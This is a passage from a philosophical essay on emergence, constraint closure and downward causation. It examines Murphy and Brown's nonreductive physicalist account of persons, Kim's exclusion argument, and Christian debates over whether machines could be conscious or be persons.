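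Her contrast between this and a governor from outside combines two differences. They are whether the control belongs to a separate part or to the way all the parts interact, and whether the system produced the control or somebody else installed it. Living things can themselves produce the separate parts that control them. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, argue that regulation in an organism requires a dedicated subsystem that controls its basic processes of production and maintenance. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, makes a protein that blocks the genes for digesting lactose until lactose is available. This protein is a separate part, like the weights on a steam engine's governor, even though the bacterium makes it.

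A dedicated controller is therefore not evidence that a system lacks the organization of a living thing. If an organism and a steam engine differ importantly in this respect, the difference must be in where the controller comes from and what maintains it.

### Constraints that maintain one another

Juarrero says that self-organization depends on the "closure" of constraints, in which a chain of influences leads back to where it began. Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno and Maël Montévil, who work across philosophy and theoretical biology, have defined the term more exactly. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) trace the idea to Immanuel Kant, who thought that the parts of an organism produce one another.

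Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, begin by separating constraints from processes. They define a constraint on a process as something that affects how the process goes, and whose features responsible for that effect are the same at the end of the process as at the start. Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen because they direct it to the body's cells and keep their shape while it passes. The oxygen is not a constraint, because the cells use it up.

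This definition depends on the time scale. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, changes briefly as it binds to other molecules but returns to its original form when the reaction is over, so it is a constraint on that reaction. Over a longer period it breaks down, and the cell has to replace it. If another constraint acts on the process that makes the replacement, the enzyme *depends* on that constraint.

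*Constraint closure* exists when each constraint in a set depends directly on another member of the set and helps to produce or maintain another member. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not be divisible into two closed sets, since these would be two systems. They require direct dependence to exclude looser kinds of cooperation. For example, hunters and cooks in a human group may rely on one another, but several other processes come between the hunt and the upkeep of the cook.

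A living cell has closure because its constraints depend on one another. Its enzymes speed up reactions that would otherwise be far too slow to keep it alive. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, assemble these enzymes by following messenger RNA, and neither the ribosomes nor the RNA are used up in the process. Ribosomes consist of RNA and protein. Enzymes copy that RNA from the cell's DNA and help to fit the pieces together, and ribosomes make those enzymes too. The membrane holds everything in place, and enzymes make its materials. Each of these constraints would eventually disappear without the others. The cell still has to take in energy and matter as food, so only its constraints are closed.

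This also helps with the objection that constraints only remove possibilities. Montévil and Mossio point out that most reactions an enzyme catalyzes could happen without it, but might take centuries. Over very long periods, the enzyme only favors some outcomes over others, but within a cell's lifetime it allows outcomes that otherwise would not occur. They conclude that Juarrero is right to call such constraints creative, as long as she is referring to short time scales.

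Some cycles, such as the water cycle, lack closure. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and water from the sea forms clouds that produce more rain. Each of these turns into the next rather than acting as a lasting constraint on how the next one forms. Mossio and Bich note that the slope of the land directs the river, and that the water cycle does not create this slope. Rivers wear away their beds, but the cycle would continue even if they did not.

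A convection cell lacks closure for a similar reason. The plates, the heater and gravity constrain the flow, but the flow produces none of them. The system produces at most one constraint, the roll pattern itself, which could count as a constraint on the water because it lasts much longer than one molecule's trip around a roll. Closure needs several constraints that maintain one another. The convection cell is still a dissipative structure, because a flow of energy sustains its ordered pattern.

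Mossio and Bich report a dispute over whether such structures maintain themselves even in a weaker sense. The philosopher Mark Bickhard thinks they do and gives the example of a candle flame, which keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporizes wax for fuel, draws in fresh air and carries away waste gases. Others reply that outside conditions are enough to explain such patterns.

Both sides may be right about different cases. If someone stops the rolls in a heated layer of water, the rolls will form again, because the temperature difference is enough to produce them. The rolls even tend to reduce that difference, since they carry heat upward faster than conduction would. A candle that someone blows out stays out, although the wax, wick and air remain, because it has lost the heat of the flame. The flame therefore contributes to its own survival in a way that the rolls do not, though it too lacks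 closure, because it makes neither the wax nor the wick.

The brain is a harder case. It needs a constant supply of energy, its neurons affect one another, and its past experience changes its present activity. It also helps keep itself alive by controlling breathing and eating. But it depends on the heart, lungs and liver, and Montévil and Mossio do not count a part as closed if it belongs to a larger closed system. On their account, closure belongs to the whole organism, so if thought requires closure, it requires a living body and not just a brain.

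Montévil and Mossio also contrast organisms with computers, whose components do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. The contrast concerns what keeps the parts in existence, so the parts of a computer may still affect one another. A system can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. For example, a snow crystal carries traces of its history without a flow of energy, while an ordinary lamp uses energy although its atoms emit light independently.

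| Condition | Convection cell | Candle flame | Living cell | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy flow: it needs a supply of energy or matter to keep going | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation: what one part does depends on what others do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| History: its past affects what it does under the same outside conditions | Slightly, in which way the rolls turn | Slightly, in whether anyone has lit it | Yes | Yes |
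| Self-maintenance: its activity helps to preserve the conditions it needs | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the body |
| Closure: its constraints produce or maintain one another | No | No | Yes | Only as part of the organism |

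## What Murphy and Brown say a person is

A water molecule in a convection cell can do little except move. Murphy and Brown need more than this to explain people: parts that can do several different things, and a whole that affects which of them each part does. Murphy's main example in her 2008 paper is a colony of harvester ants. She says that nobody could fully describe a human being as a dynamical system, whereas an ant colony is easy to grasp. Ants also suit her because Campbell had used their jaws to explain downward causation.

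### The ant colony

A harvester ant queen lives deep in the burrow with some of the workers. Other workers stay near the surface, where some look for food, some carry away trash and some carry away the dead. The ants put their trash pile and their cemetery as far as possible from each other and from the colony, although no ant planned the layout. If something disturbs the nest, workers carry the queen down an escape route. Workers also change jobs as conditions change, for example from building the nest to looking for food. Murphy takes her facts about the ants mainly from the biologist Deborah Gordon and from *Emergence* (2001), a popular book by Steven Johnson.

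A colony's behavior changes with age too. A colony can last fifteen years, as long as its queen lives, but each worker lives only about a year. When Gordon repeated an experiment every week, older colonies responded the same way each time and younger ones did not. Older colonies that met a neighboring colony one day were likely to avoid it the next, while younger ones were more aggressive. The workers in an old colony are no older than those in a young one, so they cannot have learned this from years of experience. Murphy says nobody had yet explained the change. Older colonies are larger, so chance differences between their workers may average out, but that would explain only why these colonies are more consistent, not why they avoid their neighbors.

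Biologists better understand how the ants divide their work. Ants communicate largely with *pheromones*, chemicals that other ants can smell. According to Gordon, each ant also keeps track of how often she meets ants doing various jobs. Murphy illustrates this with a hypothetical rule from Johnson. Suppose a forager, an ant looking for food, expects to meet three other foragers a minute. If she meets more, she returns to the nest.

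In this example, the density of foragers is the property of the whole that constrains each ant. It does not push her toward the nest, but it changes how likely she is to meet a fourth forager within a minute. If the ants meet at random, *m* times a minute on average, the chance of more than three meetings in a given minute is

1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6)

| Average meetings per minute | Chance of more than three |
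|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 6 | 85% |

If the density doubles, so that an ant meets an average of six others a minute instead of three, her chance of going home in that minute rises from 35% to 85%. Each ant that goes home in turn lowers the density, leaving fewer for the others to meet. The colony can therefore correct an excess of foragers even though no ant knows how many there are.

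Murphy notes that an ant alone on a table runs about in all directions. Somebody could force it to go one way, which she counts as a context-free constraint. In the colony, what the ant does also depends on what the other ants are doing and have done. She adds that all the ants have the same DNA and take on different roles only within the colony. The claim about DNA is not quite right, since the workers are sisters or half-sisters, not clones. But her argument requires only that the same ant can do different jobs, as Gordon's ants can.

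A reductionist may reply that the ants' rules and positions explain everything the colony does, and a programmer could give the same rules to simulated ants. Murphy takes it for granted that an ant is active and could do many things, and she wants people to start instead by asking what narrows these down to the one it does.

### From ants to people

An ant colony is still much simpler than a person. Murphy ranks it with the simplest many-celled organisms because ants, like the cells of those organisms, communicate only locally, using molecules. These organisms have no nervous system. In animals that do, nerve cells can connect distant parts of the body. More complex animals have more specialized and more closely connected parts, and their behavior is more flexible. Large brains also have many *recurrent* connections, through which signals from a group of cells return to affect that group.

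Connections alone do not explain how an animal pursues a goal, so Murphy and Brown turn to Donald MacKay, a British physicist who became a brain researcher. According to Daniel Lim's review of *Did My Neurons Make Me Do It?*, their basic model is MacKay's loop of action, feedback, evaluation and further action. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee, for example, takes a step, sees the coffee slosh toward the rim, judges that it may spill and slows down.

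One of Murphy and Brown's examples of such a loop is a heating system controlled by a thermostat. They consider the whole system, including the room, self-maintaining because it keeps a steady temperature whatever the weather. This is a weaker sense of self-maintenance than a candle flame's, since the flame keeps itself burning but the room's warmth does nothing to keep the furnace in repair.

Living things have more elaborate loops. A single-celled protozoan can detect a chemical, evaluate it as toxic and move away. An animal with some short-term memory and a simple supervisory system can adjust its behavior as it acts, which Murphy and Brown call "unreflective adaptive action." When some loops evaluate what other loops are doing, the animal can use representations, and its action becomes "reflective." People can also use these representations to imagine the results of an action without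 taking it. For example, someone who has written an angry email can imagine the reply and delete the draft.

Much of what people think with comes from their culture. Murphy says that culture "scaffolds" the mind, a term borrowed from the philosopher Andy Clark. A student doing long division, for instance, relies on written numerals and on a method that other people invented. Murphy and Brown therefore reject what they call Cartesian materialism, which replaces the soul with the brain but still treats the mind as something inside the head. They think the mind is what happens when a brain in a body deals with the world.

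Brown has since developed this idea with Brad Strawn, a psychologist at Fuller. Their book *The Physical Nature of Christian Life* (2012) applies an embodied view of human nature to church life. In Fuller Studio's *Warren Brown and Brad Strawn on Extended Cognition* (2021), they discuss religious practices and communities in terms of *extended cognition*, the theory that thinking can include things outside a person's body. The usual example is a man with memory loss who uses a notebook as other people use memory. In a congregation, a hymnal might do something similar. By the same reasoning, a phone or a chatbot could become part of somebody's thinking, which would make it part of a person but not a person in its own right.

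### Meaning and reasons

Murphy and Brown (2007) devote a chapter, "How Can Neural Nets Mean?", to the objection that physical things such as brain cells cannot be about anything. In Murphy's summary, the problem arises only for people who think of meaning as a private act inside the mind. She finds it no more mysterious that people use the word "chair" to refer to chairs than that they sit in them, since they learn to do both in a world they share with others.

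As Lim explains the theory, a perception of a carrot refers to the carrot because the perception is a "conditional readiness to reckon" with the carrot. The perceiver is ready to eat the carrot if hungry, or to step over it if it is on the floor. The representation therefore belongs to the whole system that would carry out such actions, not to a few cells that become active at the sight of carrots.

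A theory of meaning also has to allow for mistakes. If a frog snaps at a dark pellet, its brain has treated the pellet as food, but a critic could ask why this is an error and not just a readiness to eat pellets. Murphy and Brown answer this with evolution. The response to small dark things spread among frogs because it helped them catch insects, so its function is to catch insects, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. This explanation works less well for words. Natural selection cannot have prepared anybody's brain for the word "mortgage," so the standard for using it correctly has to come from other speakers. Murphy and Brown can accept this, since they agree with Wittgenstein that the meaning of words must be publicly accessible.

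They then ask how reasons can affect a brain, a question that Murphy divides in two. One part is how a series of brain events comes to follow a rational pattern. Her earlier work on how the environment strengthens some neural connections suggests an answer. A child who says seven times eight is 54 gets corrected until they reliably answer 56. The rules of arithmetic then help explain why the child's brain has the connections it has.

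The other part is the difference mental capacities make to what an organism can do. Here Murphy and Brown return to the heating system, where the metal coil in the thermostat bends as the temperature changes. The coil would also bend if it were lying on a table, but its bending carries information only when the coil is part of a system that can use it to switch the furnace on or off. They argue that a reason likewise belongs to a whole system that is ready to act, rather than to one isolated brain state. Lim reports that they build this into their definition of supervenience by adding that the relation holds only under certain circumstances.

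The coil is a better example than Murphy's lamp in the window, because a coil connected to a furnace has effects that a loose coil lacks. A reductionist can still attribute these effects to the coil, the wires and the furnace.

### Responsibility and self-knowledge

Other animals also act, remember and represent things, so Murphy and Brown need to explain what makes human beings morally responsible. Murphy names symbolic language and the ability to evaluate one's own behavior and thinking as the two crucial developments. They take their account of moral agency from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In their version, people are morally responsible when they can evaluate what shapes their actions "in light of some concept of the good" (quoted in Neil Levy's 2008 review of *Did My Neurons Make Me Do It?*).

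A hungry dog may hesitate before stealing a sausage because it expects a scolding. A hungry person can also ask whether hunger is a good enough reason to steal. According to Murphy, this ability requires a sense of self, the power to represent the future and a sophisticated language. Language lets people state a reason, compare it with other reasons and hear what somebody else thinks of it.

Murphy and Brown do not claim that people are the ultimate source of what they do. Everyone's character has causes that began before they could choose anything. But people keep evaluating and changing how they act, which changes what they will be like later. Lim explains that for Murphy and Brown it is enough if this activity is the "primary" source of an action, whether or not determinism is true.

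Levy objects that their definition does not exclude actions that result from manipulation, coercion or compulsion. Someone with kleptomania, for example, may know that stealing is wrong, judge her own urge to be a bad reason, and steal anyway because she cannot stop. She has the ability the definition requires, but many people would not hold her responsible for the theft. Levy allows that the definition may be a satisfactory account of moral agency, which concerns what kind of being someone is. So his objection weakens Murphy and Brown's theory of responsible action more than their view of what a person is.

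Their treatment of consciousness is more doubtful. They explain it as knowledge of one's own knowledge, and their evidence comes from *blindsight*. People with this condition have damage to the visual part of the brain and report seeing nothing in some of their field of vision, but they often guess correctly what is there when asked. Murphy and Brown think these people do not use the information unprompted because they do not know they have it. They dismiss as incoherent the question of whether someone could have such second-order knowledge without being conscious.

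Levy does not think the question is incoherent. If a brain can hold information unconsciously, as in blindsight, he sees no reason it could not also hold information about that information unconsciously. He mentions a patient of the psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale who apparently uses visual information without prompting and without being conscious of it. She could post a card through a slot although she could not say which way the slot was facing. Lim similarly objects that engineers could design a computer with many levels of loops, some monitoring others, and people would not conclude from this that it was conscious.

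### What the account implies for machines

Lim calls the modern computer a paradigm example of the architecture Murphy and Brown describe. He concludes that on their view a sufficiently sophisticated computer would be conscious, and he regards this as a reason to reject the view. Neither he nor Levy attributes to Murphy and Brown any opinion on whether a computer could be conscious or be a person.

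Murphy's 2008 paper does not discuss computers or robots. Her summary of the chapter "How Can Neural Nets Mean?" is about what the brain needs in order to use symbols, and it does not mention artificial networks. The heating system is a machine, but Murphy and Brown use it to explain organisms. In her 1999 article, Murphy had similarly used a network that learned to tell mines from rocks, as a model of how a brain might learn.

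AI and Faith, an organization that brings religious perspectives to debates about AI, describes the "soulishness" in Murphy and Brown's theory as emerging from biological matter. This is true of every known person, but Murphy and Brown's argument depends on what the matter does, and neither the loops nor the ability to evaluate reasons requires living cells by definition.

Their account would still exclude many machines. A program that produced sentences would not understand them in Murphy and Brown's sense unless it could also act on what they were about. Some theologians reply that a program without a robot still has a body of a kind, since it runs on hardware, takes in data and affects the people who use it. Murphy and Brown would mainly ask whether the program could find out the results of its actions and evaluate them. A robot that did this, talked with people and judged its own reasons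 by some idea of the good would seem to meet their conditions. To exclude it, they would have to add another condition, such as constraint closure, which would require the robot to maintain its own parts.

### Other Christians on machine persons

Neither nonreductive physicalism nor substance dualism, the belief that people have a separate, immaterial soul, settles whether a computer could be conscious. A physicalist may think that only living tissue can be conscious, and a dualist may think that God could give a soul to a machine, as Alan Turing pointed out in 1950 when he answered a theological objection to thinking machines. Christian Research Institute's *Digital Souls* therefore oversimplifies when it suggests that a Christian's view of conscious computers will depend on which of the two positions they choose.

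William Dembski, a Christian philosopher and mathematician, took the strictest position in 1991, when he wrote that his theology "would crumble with the advent of intelligent machines." Russell Bjork, a computer scientist at Gordon College, a Christian college in Massachusetts, quotes this remark in *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul* (2008) and argues that Christians need not worry. He points out that in Genesis 2:7 Adam "became a living soul" rather than receiving one. The first two chapters of Genesis use the same Hebrew phrase five more times, always for animals.

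Bjork defines a person as someone with the capacity for a first-person perspective, and he thinks this capacity may emerge from the interaction of neurons. Like Murphy, he compares this emergence to an ant colony. He also thinks the theory makes sense of identical twins, who begin as one embryo. Anyone who believes that God creates a soul at conception has to explain how one embryo with one soul becomes two people. If personhood emerges much later, each twin can develop it separately.

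Bjork concludes that there is no theological reason in principle why personhood could not also emerge from a sufficiently complex machine. He rightly leaves open whether anyone could build one, since the fact that neurons can produce a person does not show that other materials can. He also considers whether such a machine would be in the image of God, as Genesis says humans are. If that image consisted of rationality, building a rational machine would seem idolatrous. But many theologians interpret the image differently, and Bjork thinks human worth depends on God's purposes for people, not on how they are made. He compares human beings to a child who fears that a parent will love him less when a sibling is born.

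One alternative is to interpret both personhood and the image of God in terms of relationships. In *The Relational Turn in Understanding Personhood*, Watts and Dorobantu (2023) believe that relationships with others make human beings what they are, and that people need certain capacities to have them. They say that nobody should rule out robot persons, although Dorobantu has argued that the relational approach distinguishes humans from intelligent machines more convincingly than others do. They also criticize the way engineers have designed AI so far.

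In 2023, for example, Watts and Dorobantu denied that ChatGPT had any relational intelligence, because it responded to what people wrote without forming any idea of who they were. Chatbots that store information about their users have since weakened this criticism, although storing facts about someone is not the same as being their friend. Watts and Dorobantu also discuss a program by the computer scientist William Clocksin in which simulated agents, each with its own needs, values and memories, form something like friendships. The agents use information about one another, but Watts and Dorobantu doubt that the computer running them is itself in any relationship.

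They report the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's suggestion that humans and machines differ in this respect because people can think much more than they can say, and so have to work out what is going on in one another's minds. Computers can pass on far more of what they compute, so they have never needed to do this. If Lawrence is right, the difference comes from the conditions in which human intelligence developed, and engineers might be able to reproduce some of those conditions.

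Two other contributors to the same issue of *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, also leave the possibility open, according to Watts and Dorobantu's summaries of their articles. Michael Reiss doubts the obvious reasons why robots could never become persons. People accept newborn babies as persons before they have the usual capacities, and he questions whether a person has to be made of carbon compounds. Léon Turner considers whether relationships and a sense of one's own life story could determine whether something is a person, but expects borderline cases whatever the test. He suggests that people may have to rely on recognizing a person when they meet one. That test would be risky for machines, because engineers can design them to seem like persons.

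Barbour (1999), in *Neuroscience, Artificial Intelligence, and Human Nature*, is more skeptical. Ian Barbour was a physicist and scholar of religion who presented an early version of this article at a 1998 conference whose proceedings Murphy helped edit. Some of his doubts are about design. He thought robots would need years of taking part in human life to become socialized, as children do. He was encouraged by Cog, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that learned by practice to coordinate its head and hands, but its social abilities were still elementary.

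Barbour's main doubt is about materials: he suspects that consciousness depends on properties of nerve cells, or on kinds of organization, that silicon systems cannot match. He does not think anyone can rule out conscious computers on metaphysical grounds, but says there may be "empirical grounds" for their impossibility. Such a limit would be a fact about nature, not a religious doctrine or a fault in present designs. If it held for every possible silicon system, better engineering could not remove it. Barbour admits that too little is known to settle the question. He adds that if robots could suffer, people would have a duty to limit their suffering.

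The differences Barbour lists do not establish such a bar. He writes that a brain has 1,000 trillion neurons, which is more than ten thousand times too many, although it is a reasonable upper estimate for the connections between them. Nonliving systems can also have large numbers of connections. Barbour adds that neurons communicate through continuously varying quantities, such as how often they fire, while computers are digital. Bjork also notes that neurons are analog devices and that engineers almost always simulate neural networks on digital computers. But neither explains why consciousness would need continuous signals.

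## Whether constraint is a kind of downward causation

Murphy and Brown's account of a person depends on wholes affecting what their parts do. Kim objects that a physicalist cannot consistently accept such effects. His argument does not depend on the details of the brain, so it would apply equally to a thinking computer.

### Kim's argument

Fournier (2013), in *The Conceptual Span and Plausibility of Emergence*, illustrates the problem with a phone call. A caller says something insulting, and the listener gets angry and hangs up. Most people would say that anger made the listener's hand move. Kim's argument against them has three premises:

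- *Dependence.* Mental states depend on physical ones, so nobody's anger can change unless something physical changes too.
- *Physical closure.* Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For the hand, this is a chain of activity in nerves and muscles.
- *Exclusion.* An event with one sufficient cause does not also have a second, separate one, except in rare coincidences, as when two assassins' bullets reach the same heart at once.

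Trenton Merricks's *Review of Kim* sets out the argument that if nerves and muscles are enough to move the hand, anger cannot be a further cause. On this argument, the anger either is the same thing as some of the physical activity or has no influence on the hand.

The dependence premise extends the argument to thoughts that cause other thoughts. Suppose that feeling insulted caused the anger. Because the anger depends on a brain state, the feeling could produce it only by producing that brain state, which an earlier brain state has already produced. The argument doesn't require determinism, because if some physical events happen by chance, physical closure means that physical conditions fix their probabilities.

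Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, presents the problem as four claims that cannot all be true: mental properties are distinct from physical ones, physical explanations are complete, mental properties causally explain events, and a complete explanation in terms of one set of properties rules out others. Nonreductive physicalists want to keep the first three, so the fourth is the obvious one to attack. Murphy says that her kind of downward causation does not violate physical closure, so she has to show that a constraint and a push can both cause the same event without competing.

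### Causes that do not push

Potter and Mitchell (2025), in *Beyond Mechanism*, distinguish causes that produce an effect from causes that make a difference to it. A ball that breaks a window produces the break by transferring energy to the glass. The strength of the glass transfers no energy, but it makes a difference because tougher glass would have survived. The ball and the weakness of the glass are compatible explanations of the break. Potter and Mitchell count constraints as difference-making causes.

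They apply the idea to neurons. Whether a neuron fires depends on both the signals that reach it and what the neuroscientist Peter Tse calls its criteria for firing. The strength of the neuron's connections and its own electrical state together set these criteria. One neuron may need many signals within a short time, while another may need signals from a particular combination of cells. Learning can change the criteria, so that the same signals later have a different effect.

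*How Physical Information Underlies Causation and the Emergence of Systems* uses a similar distinction to answer Kim. It accepts that exclusion holds for forces, which act only at the lowest level, but argues that the arrangement of particles can constrain those forces from several levels at once.

Kim's premise is about physical causes, which include how matter is arranged as well as the forces acting on it. Forces alone determine very little. An astronomer can't use the law of gravity to predict where Mars will be next week without also knowing where Mars and the Sun are now. Likewise, a sufficient physical cause of the hand's movement includes where the neurons are and how strongly they connect. A constraint that consists of this arrangement therefore adds nothing to the physical cause. Kim can accept the constraint as a cause because it is already physical.

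Winning and Bechtel (2018), in *Rethinking Causality in Biological and Neural Mechanisms*, make a stronger claim, that constraints are what give objects their causal powers. They take the notion from classical mechanics. Suppose two small balls can move freely on a table. Their positions take four numbers, two for each ball. If a rigid rod of length *L* joins them, the positions must also satisfy

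(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)² = *L*²

Now three numbers are enough, such as the two coordinates of one ball and the angle of the rod. The joined balls have fewer possible arrangements, but they can do things the loose balls could not, such as act as a lever. Winning and Bechtel point out that one cannot tell from the force laws which particles have formed a rigid object. Scientists have to find this out and add it to their equations, which makes the science of large objects partly independent of the science of small ones.

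This establishes that laws are not enough without facts about arrangement, but it leaves open whether the two together are enough. The rod stays rigid because of electrical forces between its atoms, and someone who knew the state of every atom would not need to add the rod as a separate fact.

Constraints in mechanics also involve forces. A pendulum's rod pulls on the weight throughout the swing. Because it pulls at right angles to the motion, it changes the weight's direction without giving it energy. The rod therefore meets Juarrero's 2023 condition that a constraint transfer no kinetic energy directly. Yet it works by what Murphy's imagined critic calls "the usual physical means," so its action isn't spooky and a reductionist can accept all of it.

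### Running the same system again

Murphy states the reductionist's challenge in her 2008 paper. If we put every part back where it started and let everything run again, she asks, "will the entire system follow exactly the same path?" A reductionist expects that it will, apart from any real chance at the bottom level.

Murphy does not answer yes or no. She replies that a systems theorist instead asks why such similar patterns arise "starting from so wide a variety of initial conditions", given that no two ant colonies are ever identical. She thinks this is hard to make sense of if all causation runs from the bottom up.

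A reductionist can answer her question without conceding anything. Repeatedly applying the rule "halve the number and add one" gives results that approach 2 from any starting number, and starting twice from 10 gives the same sequence both times. One simple rule thus explains both exact repetition and similar endings from different beginnings.

The philosopher Mark Bedau has built such patterns into a reductionist theory. In *How causal is "circular causality"?*, Schmietendorf (2026) contrasts this theory with antireductionist ones. Bedau calls a pattern *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the earlier states of the parts, but only by working through what the parts do step by step. Some of these patterns are also robust, meaning they appear whatever the details of the starting point. Bedau allows that a whole can affect its parts at a later time, but he treats its influence as the combined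 influence of the parts. Murphy's varied beginnings are no evidence against reductionism, because Bedau's reductionist theory already includes them.

She also gives reasons to doubt determinism. For example, no real system is isolated from its surroundings, and the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield has argued that whether some equations count as deterministic depends on what one includes in a system's state. But the imagined replay can restore the surroundings too. If chance plays a part, the reductionist can ask whether the same parts in the same positions would have the same probabilities of behaving in each possible way. Even if determinism is false, it doesn't follow that the whole influences those probabilities.

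Murphy could have made a stronger reply. To find out whether something makes a difference, one has to change it, and a replay changes nothing. If someone restarted a soccer match with everything exactly as before, it would presumably end with the same score. This would not show that the referee made no difference, because the referee would be the same both times. Taking an ant out of the colony and putting it on a table is a change of the right kind, and the ant then behaves differently, so the colony does make a difference to the ant.

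So the reductionist and Murphy are making different comparisons. A replay keeps the organization fixed, so it cannot show that organization is irrelevant, but it can show whether anything besides the parts, their arrangement and chance affects the result. Murphy gives no reason to think that anything does.

*Quantifying emergent complexity* makes a related distinction between prediction and causation. In principle, one could predict a thermostat's reading from all the particles in the room, but the particles would be a poor guide to what causes the reading. It would stay the same if two air molecules swapped velocities but change if the molecules' average energy rose enough, so temperature is the better candidate for the cause. Kim could accept this, because the air's temperature is itself a physical fact about its molecules. Anger could be a cause in the same way, but only if it too is a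 physical fact about how a brain or body is organized.

### Can a whole act on what it consists of?

The philosopher Mario Bunge objected in 1979 to the idea of action between levels. In a passage Juarrero quotes, he says that a level "is not a thing but a set and therefore a concept." A set, such as the set of all mammals, cannot act on anything, although its members can. Bunge therefore takes talk of a higher level controlling a lower one to be shorthand or metaphor.

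Juarrero answers that complex systems prove Bunge wrong, because new kinds of causes appear when they form. She also thinks he is biased toward things and against relations. She says it "begs the question" to deny that wholes affect their parts just because wholes don't push them, since this assumes that every cause works the way one billiard ball moves another.

She is right about the billiard balls. Bunge's point also applies better to levels than to wholes, since a beehive is a physical object, not a set or a concept. But complex systems alone cannot have proved him wrong, because he could accept every observation about hives and still describe what happens in them as bees acting on bees.

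Juarrero's insistence that a whole is not separate from its parts raises a harder problem, which Schmietendorf explains with Sperry's example of a vortex. If the water's motion causes the vortex and the vortex causes the water's motion, the motion seems to cause itself. Kim asked how something that exists entirely because of its parts could also influence them. The simplest solution is that the pattern of flow at one moment affects where the water goes next, which affects the later pattern, so nothing has to cause itself.

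The philosopher of physics Robert Bishop instead argues that a convection cell constrains the water in it at the same time as the water makes up the cell. He regards the cell as a *formal cause*, Aristotle's term for the organization that makes a thing what it is. Schmietendorf explains that this works because Bishop and the cosmologist George Ellis think that the laws governing the smallest parts only partly determine what those parts do, and that the larger context determines the rest. They therefore reject physical closure, which Murphy wants to keep.

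Convection gives little support to the claim that constraints fill a gap in what determines the parts' behavior. The physicist Hermann Haken's theory of self-organization covers convection cells, and Schmietendorf notes that it assumes no such gap, because its equations fully specify what the parts do. She calls the claim speculative unless someone can substantiate it. She also cites the philosopher Achim Stephan's warning that, although a single number can describe how strongly the convection rolls turn near the threshold, it does not follow that this number stands for something that causes the molecules to move.

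Fournier uses relativity to argue against simultaneous causation. Nothing travels faster than light, so the water cannot all start to follow a new pattern at once. He is right that the pattern takes time to form, since heat takes about three minutes to spread through 5 millimeters of water and the rolls need time to grow. But he is wrong that the rolls start when a wave of sufficiently hot water has moved up through the layer, because they depend on the temperature difference between top and bottom. His argument also does not apply to Bishop's claim about a roll that already exists, because that claim does not involve a signal traveling anywhere.

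Nerve cells provide a clearer case of influence from a larger scale. A nerve cell's membrane contains channels that electrically charged particles can pass through. The voltage across the membrane affects whether a channel opens, and the charge passing through an open channel changes the voltage. An experimenter can set the voltage and watch the channels respond after a very short delay. The philosopher James Woodward accepts this as top-down causation between two variables, the voltage and the state of the channels, but he still thinks it is incoherent to say that a whole affects its own parts.

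In *The Philosopher's Error*, Amin (2024) finds this an uncomfortable compromise and defends the stronger claim. Amin relies on the philosopher Lauren Ross, who counts a constraint as a cause if changing it would reliably change the outcome, as moving a riverbank changes the course of the river. Amin's main example is the *connectome*, the network of connections in the brain. In 2022, Weninger and colleagues compared a model of this network with a randomized version that had the same number and strength of connections. They calculated how much energy each would need to move between patterns of brain activity. The real network needed less, and the difference was greatest for reaching rare patterns, such as those linked to social thinking. Amin concludes that the connectome constrains the smaller mechanisms that make it up.

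The study is good evidence that the brain's wiring makes a difference to its activity, although it compared models and did not alter anyone's wiring. But the wiring does not consist of the activity it constrains, just as a riverbank does not consist of river water. Ross says that people understand constraints to be external to the process they limit, and Amin applies this condition to the connectome. The connectome is therefore an example of one physical structure constraining a process inside it. The membrane comes closer to what Amin wants, because the channels help to create the voltage that then affects them, but every step in that process is still an ordinary electrical one.

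### Explanation or causation

The philosopher John Heil thinks that such cases involve "downward causal explanation, but not downward causation." *Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss*, which quotes Heil's 2023 article on emergence, includes the example of a rolling wheel. One can explain why a particle in the rim moved by saying that the wheel rolled. For Heil, this explanation refers to all the interactions among the wheel's parts at once. Molecules do behave in new ways together, but because of powers that each of them has, not because the whole exerts an extra force on them.

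The anthropologist Terrence Deacon describes the same facts differently. He agrees that an inventory of a system's matter and energy leaves nothing out. But someone who takes the system apart to study the pieces may lose the constraints, which depend on how the pieces were related. You can't tell from a list of a clock's parts which gear turns which. Deacon is willing to call the organization a formal cause in Aristotle's sense.

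Heil and Deacon do not seem to disagree about what any molecule will do. Heil is right that the wheel is not an additional cause if "cause" means something that produces an effect by force. But if a cause is anything that makes a difference, the wheel's organization is a cause, because the same particles in a heap would not have rolled. Murphy and Brown can use this second meaning to say that a person's reasons affect what the person does, but they cannot then claim to have discovered influences that reductionists have overlooked.

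Tom Clark reads Murphy and Brown in this modest way in *Causal Powers of the Natural Mind*, his mostly favorable 2008 review of their book. Clark, who believes in neither God nor souls, finds no mental force in their theory that breaks the laws of physics. It is "all matter acting on matter," he writes, although physical laws do not describe the patterns typical of minds. He therefore doubts that Murphy and Brown differ much from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They accuse Dennett of explaining only how complex machines could "appear to have" language, beliefs and free will. Clark replies that Dennett, too, thinks people really can control themselves and respond to reasons.

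Clark also points out a concession that Murphy and Brown make about *qualia*, the felt qualities of experiences, such as what it is like to see red. They say that we can explain the difference between seeing red and seeing green by its effects, but that the redness itself does not reduce in this way and therefore has no effects. Clark finds this ironic because they defend irreducibility in order to save mental causes, yet here irreducibility prevents something mental from being a cause. Their concession fits Kim's argument. Something mental can have effects if, and only if, it consists in how a physical system is organized.

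A Thomist, a follower of Thomas Aquinas, would reject the whole approach. Jeffreys (2004), in *The Soul is Alive and Well*, criticizes Murphy's earlier work for never explaining how brain chemistry could produce love or moral awareness. In Thomist philosophy, a cause cannot give what it does not have, so no effect can be more perfect than all its causes together. Jeffreys accepts that wholes have some features their parts lack, but not that these features can be of a higher order. He calls the appearance of mind without an adequate cause "a metaphysical sleight of hand."

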